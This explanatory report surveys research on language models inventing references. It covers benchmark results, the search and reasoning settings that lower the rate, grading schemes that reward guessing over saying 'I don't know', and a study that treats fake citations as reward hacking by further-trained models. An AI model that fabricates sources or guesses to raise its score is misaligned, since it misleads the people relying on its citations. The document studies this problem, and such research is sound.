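There is some reason to think the models didn't use a search tool. Queen and Zou used the same setup for all 20 models, including open-weight models, which don't come with a search engine. The simplest setup to apply to all of them would be to send the prompt and record the reply. But this is only an inference, because researchers can connect an open-weight model to a search tool.

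Web search could make enough difference to change the verdict. The Decoder reports that on HalluHard's research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 made reference errors in 38.6% of cases without web search and in 7% with it. (HalluHard's reference check tests whether the cited source exists, so "reference error" here is closer to an invented reference than to a wrong page number.) Search alone therefore cut the rate to 18% of its former level in the same model. A similar cut would take GPT-3.5's 55% to about 10%, and the finding would be out of date without any improvement in the model itself. This illustrates the scale and is not a prediction, since GPT-3.5 might have used a search engine poorly.

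If the models in the Stanford test had no search, the improvement came from the models themselves. They either recall more real works than GPT-3.5 did or are better at leaving out works they can't recall properly. The result would then apply to people who use a model without search, such as through a program that only sends it text, at least on subjects as well covered as these 42.

If the models did have search, the comparison with 2023 changes both the model and its access to search, so the near-zero rate applies only to the two together. That rate would still be useful, because many people use chatbots that search. But it would be weak evidence of how the same model behaves without search. The HalluHard figures for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that the gap between having search and not having it can be more than 30 percentage points.

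## Why do language models invent references, and what reduces it?

Without a search tool, a language model cannot look up the references it writes. It generates them one token at a time, like all its other text, and whether a reference matches a real work depends largely on how well the model has memorised that work.

### From a surname to a DOI

Suppose a user asks for an article on short therapies for teenagers. The topic makes certain surnames likely, because they often occurred near it in the training text, and the program that runs the model picks one. That surname makes certain co-authors likely. The topic and authors make certain title words likely, and the title makes certain journals likely. The volume number is often predictable from the journal and year, because many journals publish one volume a year. The page numbers and the last part of the DOI can't be predicted from anything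 earlier in the reference, so the model has to guess them unless it has memorised them.

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. For a famous paper, nearly all of the probability falls on the right token, but for an obscure one it spreads over many tokens that would fit about equally well. The program picks one of them anyway, so the reference looks as complete as the one for the famous paper. The fake review of single-session interventions that Nature examined fits this explanation, including its DOI, which began correctly but led nowhere.

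Models learn the format of references easily because they see millions of them in training, but most papers appear in only a few. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) examined the effect of this using 100 references that GPT-4.1 produced across 20 areas of computer science. The more citations a paper had, the more accurate the model's reference to it tended to be, and above about 1,000 citations the model reproduced the details almost word for word. Citation counts are only a stand-in for how often a reference occurs in the training text, which outsiders can't see. The test also encouraged invention, because the model had to fill in a fixed format with no option to answer "I don't know".

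According to the follow-up study, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), how often a work must be cited before a model memorises its reference differs for each part of the reference. There is therefore no sharp line between recalling a work and inventing one. A model may have memorised a moderately cited paper's title and authors but not its page numbers, and it makes an error when it fills them in. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reviews earlier studies with consistent findings. When models cited real works in those studies, they got the title right most often and the DOI least often, and they often got volume and page numbers wrong.

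This may explain why, in the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 invented far fewer references than GPT-3.5 but cited real works with errors just as often. As a model learns more, it probably replaces some invented references with real ones whose details it has only partly learned.

### Why ordinary training produces guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's own doctoral dissertation, without web search. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles, with different universities and years. All three titles were wrong, though each was plausible for a researcher in Kalai's field.

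Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. They argue that such answers are ordinary statistical errors, which would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes. Their argument starts with the base model, which has completed only the first stage of training, where it learns to predict text. They relate the task of producing a valid statement to the task of recognising whether a statement is valid.

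For the recognition task, imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half false ones picked at random. Any base model can sort this pile. One simply accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, which Kalai and colleagues set at one divided by the number of possible false statements. They prove that

error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in recognising − V/E − δ

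Here V is the number of valid responses to a question and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold, as the gap between the total probability it gives to the accepted statements and their actual share of the training text. Standard training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

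The inequality follows from the two kinds of sorting error. If the sorting accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above the threshold and will sometimes produce it. Suppose instead that the sorting rejects true statements that make up 10% of the training text. A well-calibrated model must then give about 10% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Because there are few true statements and each of those below the threshold has a low probability, they can account for only a little of that 10%, and most of it goes to false statements. The factor of 2 arises because half the statements in the pile are true and half are false.

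For a person's birthday, for example, there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about 0.5%. If a well-calibrated model misjudges 10% of the birthday statements in the pile, it must get at least 19% of birthdays wrong when it generates them itself.

How often it misjudges them depends on how many birthdays it has seen only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala first proved this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the 2025 paper extends it to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. The bound builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items occurring exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item is not in the sample. The exact theorem subtracts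 a few correction terms. One of them takes off about 12 percentage points with a million training examples but only half a point with a billion, so the bound is useful only for very large training sets.

This applies less clearly to references than the birthday example suggests. A published work usually appears online more than once, on the journal's page, in databases and in other papers' bibliographies. The bound doesn't imply that a model must make errors about works it has seen many times. It does apply to obscure papers that the training text mentions once, but a user who asks for five works on Brexit doesn't need those.

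The bound also applies only to well-calibrated base models, and a chatbot built from one doesn't have to stay well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. So the near-zero rates of 2026 don't contradict the theory.

Papers in this line of work also differ on what counts as an error. According to *Innovation* (2026), Kalai and Vempala's original framework has no separate notion of truth, and a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. Under that definition, a correct reference to a real paper could count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper instead counts plausible falsehoods as errors, which is closer to what a librarian would check.

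Kalai and colleagues show that language models would make errors even if their training text had none. Real training text does contain errors, and if published papers with invented references are added to it, later models may learn some fake works as if they were real.

### Why "I don't know" loses marks

The further training that turns a base model into a chatbot is partly meant to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how the field grades them. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

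Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, the second model scores 70 and the first scores 60, even though the second gave 30 false answers. A student who leaves exam questions blank can score lower than one who guesses for the same reason.

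The proposed remedy is to announce a confidence threshold, t, in the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above the announced threshold. The table gives that score at three levels of confidence.

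| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

With a threshold of 0.5, the guessing model in the example drops to 40 points, below the careful model, which still scores 60. With a threshold of 0.75, the guessing model scores −20. For references, even 0.9 is a low threshold. Someone who will accept at most one invented work in a hundred needs a threshold of 0.99, which means a penalty of 99 points.

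Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks, including those for programming, to adopt this rule. They argue that another specialised hallucination test would change little as long as all the prominent tests reward guessing.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it shows what would maximise a model's score on public benchmarks, and developers can reward something else in training. The case rests on the mathematics and the survey of benchmarks, not on an experiment that trained the same model under both grading rules and compared the results. Grading has plausibly kept hallucination rates higher than they needed to be, but nobody knows by how much.

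### A familiar name can switch off the refusal

Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or declines. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They built a simplified copy of it out of "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features influenced each other. They then turned groups of features up or down in the real model to see whether its answers changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

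One of their prompts concerned Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to Haiku. When they had Haiku continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produced "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it replied with an apology that it couldn't find a record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and unfamiliar names strengthen them.

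When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, its features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and it replied "Basketball". The researchers also turned up the known-answer features for Batkin, which made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

The same mechanism can go wrong with papers. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined. With Karpathy, the known-name features were weakly active and held back the refusal, although the model couldn't reliably name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a Karpathy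 paper too.

The model therefore seems to have answered because it recognised the name, even though it lacked the information. A famous paper on the right subject was then a reasonable guess. Because the paper exists, the result is a reference error by the definitions used here, but the same mistake could just as easily lead to an invented title.

This evidence is limited. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present the successes. They had to push the features much harder than normal to get interesting effects, and turning up the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan. But the mechanism isn't unique to Claude. Ferrando and colleagues found matching features in one of Google's small open-weight models and confirmed their effect by intervening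 on them, according to a forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*.

Results from larger models are also consistent with this. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), the hallucination test that The Decoder described, included an additional experiment with 350 short questions. Some asked about research papers with fewer than 50 citations or works by little-known artists. Others used the same wording but asked about papers and artworks that the researchers had made up. Models were more likely to decline questions about the made-up items, and they struggled more with the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure work appears in the training data just enough to prompt a guess. If so, users are most at risk when they ask about real but little-known literature, which is where specialists spend their time.

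### Search and reasoning, which someone can switch off

Queen and Zou measured how far the rate of invented references has fallen since 2023, but a retest like theirs doesn't show why. The newer models differ from GPT-3.5 in size, training data, later training, reasoning and possibly access to search. Isolating a cause requires changing one of these and keeping the rest the same. That is easy with search and reasoning, which are settings on many models.

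Retrieval, where the model looks up documents while it answers, has the clearest effect on whether cited works exist. In HalluHard's research questions, search cut GPT-5.2's rate of failed references from 28.1% to 6.4%, with reasoning on in both cases. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell by about the same proportion. Unsupported citations fell much less, from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. The models could find a paper's title with one search but often couldn't open the PDF to check what the paper says.

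Retrieval can also correct the details of a reference. Rao and Callison-Burch asked three models with search switched on to write references to 931 papers in a standard file format, with fields such as author, year and journal. Only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field. The researchers then used a separate program, clibib, to fetch each paper's official record from bibliographic databases. After the models revised their references against these records, 78.3% were fully correct.

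When a model searched and revised in a single step, 4.8% of the changes replaced correct information with errors, compared with 0.8% when the revision came afterwards as a separate step. The measured gain may slightly overstate how much clibib helps, because the researchers also used it to build their answer key, though they cross-checked the key against other databases.

Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing, a model graded only on right answers still scores better by making something up.

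Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, has a less consistent effect. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of cases without reasoning and 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting, but the rate was higher at the medium setting (33.5%) than at the low one (28.8%). For Claude Opus 4.5, going from the low to the high setting lowered the rate only from 46.2% to 44.8%. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning versions performed about equally badly. On research questions, which are closer to a literature review, reasoning at the default setting lowered GPT-5.2's rate only from 79.4% to 75.3%.

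A claim counts as hallucinated in these rates if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, so the rates don't show how reasoning affects invented references alone. More reasoning also produced longer answers with more sources. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 cited 920 different references, up from 647 without reasoning, which gave it more chances to make errors.

It makes sense that reasoning helps less with references than with counting letters. A model can spell out a word and count because the question contains everything it needs, but it can't work out the page numbers of a paper it never memorised. Reasoning can still help it detect that it lacks the information. In the experiment with obscure and made-up works, GPT-5.2 declined significantly more often with reasoning than without, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

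Repeating a question can sometimes reveal that a model is guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, they got three different dates, though they had told it to answer only if it knew. A program can similarly ask a model several times who wrote a reference and discard the reference if the answers differ. Such methods miss errors the model makes consistently, as *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) notes of one of them.

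### Knowledge and abstention, which come from training

A good deal of evidence suggests that newer models invent fewer references because they have learned more about the literature. This evidence is indirect, because outsiders can't remove part of what a model has learned and rerun the test.

On HalluHard, hallucination rates differ between model generations as well as between small and large models. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 58.8% of cases and GPT-5 in 71.8%. On well-documented subjects, the problem had nearly disappeared by 2025. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of around 1% on such subjects without web access, from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (the safety and performance report released with the model). The 42 topics in the 2023 reference test are also well documented.

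Rao and Callison-Burch's evidence looks stronger, but it probably overstates how much memory contributes. Even with search switched on, the models they tested were 27.7 percentage points less accurate on recent papers than on highly cited older ones, and the researchers conclude that the models still rely heavily on memory. Part of the gap must have another cause, because GPT-5's knowledge ends in October 2024, yet its accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026. The researchers attribute that drop to search engines not having indexed the newest papers yet.

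Current tests of factual recall measure knowing an answer separately from admitting ignorance, which researchers call abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a set of difficult questions from many fields. Its developer, Artificial Analysis (2025), gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above zero. On the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the best score was 54 out of 100, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

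Some of that rise comes from knowledge, but the most knowledgeable model isn't necessarily the most willing to abstain. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score was 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. That means it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on roughly 70% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest such rate, at 4%.

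On the earlier set of questions, Argon abstained more often than GPT-6 Astra but also answered fewer questions correctly. Argon answered 51% correctly and Astra 63%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*. Of the questions they didn't answer correctly, Argon answered 15% wrongly and Astra 51%. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gives 54% for Astra, which changes little. The table shows what each model would score per 100 questions under different penalties.

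| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 51 | 63 |
| Wrong answers | about 7 | about 19 |
| Score with no penalty | 51 | 63 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 44 | 44 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 29 | 6 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −15 | −107 |

Astra scores higher under ordinary grading, the two tie at a penalty of 1, and Argon scores much higher when the penalty for mistakes is large. The lower rows are the relevant ones for references, because one invented work can embarrass an author.

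The scores suggest that Google trained Argon to abstain more, but they don't prove it on their own. Developers' documents don't settle the question either. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's reports about the model, says that hallucinations are down but that Google still lists them as a general limitation of such models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, without separating their effects.

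Further training doesn't always help either. Fan and colleagues cite one study in which training on human-labelled answers made a model less factual when those answers contained facts new to it. They also cite a warning from another study that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Anthropic's work on Haiku comes closest to isolating the effect of abstention. Researchers turned a refusal into an invention and back by changing a few features. This shows that abstention can prevent inventions in one model, but not that more abstention is why the rate fell between 2023 and 2026.

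GPT-6.1 Sol's results are a reason to doubt that a general tendency to admit ignorance was the main cause of the near-zero result. Of the questions Sol didn't answer correctly on the earlier recall test, it gave a wrong answer to 54% instead of saying it didn't know, which was about as bad as Astra. Yet Queen and Zou name Sol as one of two models that rarely invent references. If the tendency were general, it should have appeared on the recall test too.

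The two tests differ in how much choice they leave. A recall question asks for one particular fact, and a model that lacks it can only guess or decline. A request for five works on Stonehenge lets the model pick five it can recall well and omit the rest unnoticed, so it never has to decline. On topics like these, wider knowledge could be nearly enough by itself to prevent invented references, provided that the model chooses works it recalls well over ones it recalls only partly. Search would have a similar effect if the models had it. Running the same 42 prompts on Sol with search switched on and then off would show how much of the improvement comes from search and how much from wider knowledge.

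## Why do other recent tests still find many invented references?

Other tests published in 2026 found far higher rates of invented references than the near-zero rate that Queen and Zou reported for GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In some, models invented more than half of the works they cited. These tests used mostly older models, set different tasks and applied different rules for deciding whether a work exists. Some of these differences explain much more of the gap than others.

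### GhostCite: half of the references invented

The largest of these tests, which ZDNet Korea covered, appeared in February 2026. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) divided computer science into 40 areas and asked 13 models for references in each. Every prompt required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in a fixed format, with authors, title, venue and year. They ran half of the prompts with the settings for web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on.

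The prompts asked for 375,440 references. Some replies broke the format, so the researchers could extract only 331,809. Their program searched for each title in a computer science bibliography, Google Scholar and the open web, and rejected the reference unless it found a title that was at least about 90% similar. It rejected 50.3% of the extracted references.

| Model | Released | Share invented |
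|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | August 2025 | 14% |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 22% |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | September 2025 | 42% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 46% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 59% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | June 2025 | 72% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | April 2025 | 79% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 80% |
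| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 87% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | June 2025 | 95% |

Checking errors are unlikely to explain these rates. The researchers examined 400 of the rejected references by hand and agreed with the program on 392. They also examined 400 that it had accepted, and all were real.

### Tests that include models from 2026

The newest models tested in GhostCite date from September 2025. Maxim Topaz's group at Columbia tested later ones in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), the source of the 55% figure that Business News This Week mentioned. The group took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it. The 26 models came out between March 2023 and May 2026, and none could search the web.

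The models invented a reference in 55.4% of 24,518 responses. Among the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it gave were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate among the models that rarely declined, 13%. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of responses, so its rate must be between 13% and about 24%.

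This task is harder than the student essays of 2023, because filling a gap in a paragraph on immunology requires a paper that supports one particular sentence. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was a fabrication that Topaz's group had found in print, so there may never have been a real paper that fitted the gap.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, November 2026) tested 33 models, including some of the newest, on 500 questions about Thai law taken from court decisions. The models had to cite the sections of law that applied, and in one setting they had to do so from memory. In that setting, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none of them. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940 and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2%. The small open-weight model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53%.

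For the leading models, the Thai test agrees with the Stanford result, even without a search tool. But the Thai test is easier in one respect, because the sections of a statute are numbered consecutively. A model that knows a law's name and roughly how long it is can pick almost any number and hit a section that exists. It can't guess the title of a real journal article that way. Most of the invented references in the Thai test (16,209 of 19,815) named a law that doesn't exist, an error that guessing a section number can't prevent.

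### The age of the models

The drop from 55.4% to 35.3% in the biomedical study suggests that newer models do better within the same test. The comparison is rough because the older group contained many small models and the study didn't separate the effects of age and size. In GhostCite, a model's release date predicts very little about how often it invents references. Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 Fast came out four days apart, but one invented 24% of its references and the other 80%.

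GPT-5's age probably explains much of the gap between its 51% rate in GhostCite and the near-zero rate for GPT-6.1-Sol, also from OpenAI. Age can't explain the whole gap, since models from the first half of 2026 still invented about a third of the biomedical references. Running GPT-6.1-Sol on the GhostCite prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the task.

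### With and without search

GPT-5 can avoid inventing references almost entirely if the records are in its prompt. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* reports an experiment from August 2026 in which 11 models wrote text and chose their citations from a set of records in the prompt. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro never cited a work outside the set. The worst model, GPT-4.1 mini, went outside it in 1.1% of its citations.

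GhostCite found that turning on the search setting made no consistent difference, but this is weak evidence that search doesn't help. Xu and colleagues reached the models through an outside service, and they acknowledge that its search setting may not have activated the developers' own tools. The safest reading is that the GhostCite rates apply to models working from memory.

Real search tools are less reliable than a ready-made set of records. In April 2026, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the web links that ten systems gave in answers to 100 research questions. Eight were models with search: Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions. The other two were "deep research" agents from OpenAI and Google, which run many searches and write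 a long report.

A link counted as invented if it led nowhere and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Google's agent, which gave 113 links per question. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its links, so a long report can be more reliable than Google's. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of links were dead, including links to pages that once existed but have gone offline.

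None of the dead links from the four OpenAI models with search had ever been in the archive. This suggests the models made up those addresses instead of copying them from search results.

The researchers also collected 168,021 links from answers that three later models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) gave to questions in 32 fields. About 8% of the links were dead, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. When the same models could test their links with a small checking program and replace the bad ones, less than 1% stayed broken. GPT-5-nano had the same program but kept proposing links that it had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

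An invented link is a less serious error than an invented reference, because the article may be real and only the address wrong. The archive also misses some pages, so a few of the "invented" links probably once existed. The 3–13% therefore can't be compared directly with GPT-3.5's 55%. Search could explain nearly all of the difference between GPT-5's 51% in GhostCite and a rate near zero if the models in the Stanford test had it, but they may well not have.

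### What the prompt demands

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, changed the prompt and kept everything else the same. For their March 2026 audit, they gave 144 questions in six subject groups, from medicine to the humanities, to a Claude Sonnet model, GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-14B, all without search. The basic prompt asked for a paragraph with exactly five references. Other versions demanded recent publications, asked for a broader survey with eight references, told the model not to claim access to its training documents, or combined all three demands. The models produced 17,443 references in total.

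Of the three demands, the one for recent work reduced the share of references that the checking program could confirm by far the most. Each question came with a range of permitted years that ended in 2025 and typically covered five years. The confirmed share fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet, and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. The models mostly kept to the permitted years, with no more than 2.6% of references dated outside the range, but the program could not confirm most of the works they cited.

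GhostCite shows the same pattern across publication years. Of the references dated 2000, 27.6% were invented, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. A model's training data contains few papers from the last months it covers and none from later.

Asking for more references matters much less. In GhostCite, prompts for 30 references didn't produce consistently worse results than prompts for 10. In the March audit, Claude Sonnet did better on the survey with eight references than on the basic prompt with five (47.5% confirmed versus 38.1%), and GPT-4o did about equally well on both. The two small open-weight models did worse, probably because they soon ran out of real works they could cite.

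Asking a model for references can also lead it to invent them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (November 2026) put 900 questions on American case law, computing and medicine to open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, comparing base models with further-trained versions of them. Requesting citations sharply increased invention in the further-trained versions but not in the three original base models, and the two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points.

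A request for an equally long answer had a smaller effect, so length alone isn't the cause. Naboulsi considers two explanations that the experiment can't distinguish. Further training may have rewarded answers that look well sourced, or the models may just be following the instruction to cite something.

The 2023 prompts also required a bibliography, so the request for citations doesn't explain why the Stanford result is so much better than the others. Dates might explain part of the difference, because the 2023 questions set no date range and a model could stick to older, well-known works. But they don't explain all of it, because the models tested in GhostCite invented more than a quarter of their references even from 2000.

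### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

The 13 models in GhostCite invented an average of 28.8% of their references in computational linguistics, the lowest rate of any field, and 80.2% in digital libraries, the highest. In digital libraries, GPT-5 invented 93% of its references and Claude Sonnet 4 invented 97%, although Claude invented only 22% overall. DeepSeek's model invented 2.6% in computer vision, a field with many famous papers. The models most often repeated the titles of famous papers like these, including the one that introduced U-Net, a widely used method for analysing images.

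So a good model from 2025 already invented almost no references on a subject with plenty of well-known literature. The 42 student topics, such as Brexit and Stonehenge, are subjects of that kind. Switching from obscure areas to these topics might remove most of the invented references from the better models in GhostCite, even without a newer model. It probably wouldn't do so for the weaker models, since the average invention rate was nearly 29% even in the easiest area.

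Sometimes the prompt leads a model to invent references. Grok 4 Fast invented all its references on artificial intelligence, and the researchers found that most were recombinations of the example papers in the prompt.

### One reference, three verdicts

Suppose a model gives the right title, year and journal of a real paper but lists the wrong authors. GhostCite counts the reference as real because it compares only titles. Walters and Wilder (2023) also required the authors to match, so the reference would fail their test.

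The March audit would leave it undecided. Its program gives each reference a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.60 × title match + 0.20 × author match + 0.15 × year match + 0.05 × venue match

The example reference scores 0.60 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80. The program classifies a reference as confirmed at 0.85 or above, fabricated below 0.60 and "unresolved" in between.

This middle group is large. On the basic prompt, 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references were confirmed, 15.7% were fabricated and 46.2% were unresolved. The rate of invention is 16% if only the fabricated references count, or 62% if all the unconfirmed ones do. Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 35 unresolved references by hand and judged 16 to be fabricated and 4 to be real, while 15 stayed uncertain. If those proportions hold for Claude Sonnet, its rate is about 37%.

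The choice of matching rule can therefore more than double the measured rate of invention for the same references. But it explains almost none of GhostCite's high rate. If 2% of GhostCite's rejections were mistaken, GPT-5's rate would fall only from 51% to about 50%.

### When the checker is wrong

Some tests, and some journals and conferences, use a language model to judge whether a reference is genuine. GhostCite tested this in a small experiment with 50 valid and 50 invalid references. On average, the 13 models classified 38% correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

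*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a larger test of such checkers, first published in July 2026 and updated with new runs in September. It contains 2,526 references, some correct and others with one of 14 kinds of fault, from an invented DOI to a title that differs from the real one by a word or two. Twelve models judged the references in one public part of the set without looking anything up. They wrongly flagged between 5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 70% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the correct ones.

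False alarms matter so much because most references in real papers are fine. The table applies four models' error rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them faulty, which Kim and colleagues consider a realistic proportion for a conference.

| Checker | Faulty references caught, of 20 | Correct references flagged, of 980 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
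| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |

The problem is worse with recent papers. On a separate set with 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of them as fake, up from 41.1% for papers from 2021 to 2023. Most of the other models also did much worse on the newer papers. They had learned nothing about these papers in training and treated unfamiliar titles as fake.

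Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ends later, held steady at 12.0% and 7.3%. They may be better at recognizing gaps in their training, or their training data may have included these particular papers. But when the researchers repeated the main test in September, Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 15.4% of the correct references, up from 7.2% in May under the same model name.

Access to databases doesn't automatically help. GPT-5.1 with three databases wrongly flagged 47.8% of the correct references, because it tended to reject a paper as soon as one database lacked it. It worked better to let an ordinary lookup program settle the clear cases and pass only the doubtful ones to a model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 checking the doubtful cases, this method caught 99% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the correct ones. Kim and colleagues treat this result as a best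 case because they developed the lookup program alongside the test.

These errors affect some studies more than others. GhostCite and the biomedical study largely avoid them because they looked titles up and had people check samples or candidate matches. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to judge references. During part of the data collection, the model's searches worked badly and it failed to confirm real works, so the rates from that period are too high. The risk is greatest for references to recent papers, because checkers are most likely to reject these when they are real. Models also invent references to recent papers most often.

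### Real works with wrong details

When invented references become rare, most of the remaining errors are wrong details in references to real papers. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (July 2026) examined 641 references from mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini. Only 3% were invented, but 64% cited real papers with at least one detail wrong. ChatGPT Deep Research did best, with no invented references and 78% entirely correct.

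In the biomedical study, the errors were mostly in the authors' names. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the journal right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the model had made up the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), so a test that checked only whether papers existed would have rated them about the same. But Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of those papers and Sonnet in 28.7%.

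Opus 4.6 got every detail right in 54.6% of its responses, the highest share of any model. Even so, about 30% of its references to real, identifiable papers contained an error, compared with about 37% for GPT-5.5.

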